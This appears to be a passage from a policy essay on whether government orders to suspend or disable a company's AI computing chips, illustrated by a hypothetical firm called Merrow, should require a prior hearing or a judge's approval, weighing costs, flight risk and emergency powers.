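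If one order in five is a mistake and an early hearing would catch half the mistakes, the hearing prevents a tenth of the harm on average. That is worth $86,400 for the suspension and $1.5 million for the disabling. These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that the hearing would still be worth more for the disabling under other plausible figures.

The government's interest also favours a hearing before disabling chips. The government may have a good reason to suspend them immediately, but nobody can misuse suspended chips, so no emergency justifies destroying them before Merrow has been heard. Revoking a licence that the regulator can restore the next day is closer to suspending chips, as long as somebody outside the agency can order the licence restored.

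### Suspend first or ask first?

Officials who oppose prior approval fear that a company will move its chips if warned. This is a serious risk when the chips are in the company's own building, since a few trucks could remove 500 of them overnight. A cloud customer can't move the provider's machines, but it can copy its work elsewhere. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes.

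That is a strong argument against telling Merrow first, but a weak one against asking a judge first, because a judge can approve an order in secret, as the FISC does, and hear from the company once the order is in force. Even if she had heard only from the agency, she could ask why it wants to stop all 6,000 chips when its evidence concerns 900.

Delay is a better objection, but how serious it is depends on what could happen during the wait. When chips are about to leave a port, an hour's delay may mean the government loses track of them for good, so BIS has good reason to act without a hearing. The suspected night-time use of Merrow's chips is less urgent, because three more nights would give the foreign user 21,600 chip-hours, about a tenth of what it used in March. If the same account were running a cyberattack, even a few hours would be too long to wait.

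A legislature could let a senior official suspend computing for up to three days in an emergency, and require a judge's approval in all other cases. To continue an emergency suspension, the agency would have to persuade a judge at a hearing where Merrow could respond. If it failed, the suspension would lapse, and the agency couldn't issue another on the same facts. This would avoid the main weakness of the American denial order, which leaves both renewal and the final appeal to BIS.

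Three conditions would make the suspension easier to undo. The provider would have to save Merrow's data and keep its chips available until the hearing. The agency would have to limit the suspension as much as possible. Suspending only the suspicious account's 900 chips for three nights would cost $43,200 at the same price, a twentieth of the cost of the full suspension. And if the judge found the suspicion unfounded, the government would pay for the lost time, which would also give officials a reason to check their telemetry before acting on it.

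Requiring a judge to approve milder measures would waste her time. The agency should be able to send warnings and ask for explanations without her approval. It can also impose a fine without her, as long as Merrow doesn't have to pay until an independent court has ruled. It is harder to decide whether blacklisting needs prior approval, because suppliers and banks may drop a company the day its name appears. If there is no urgent shipment to stop, the agency could send the company its reasons and hear its reply before publishing the name. An ordinary court could examine the evidence afterwards.
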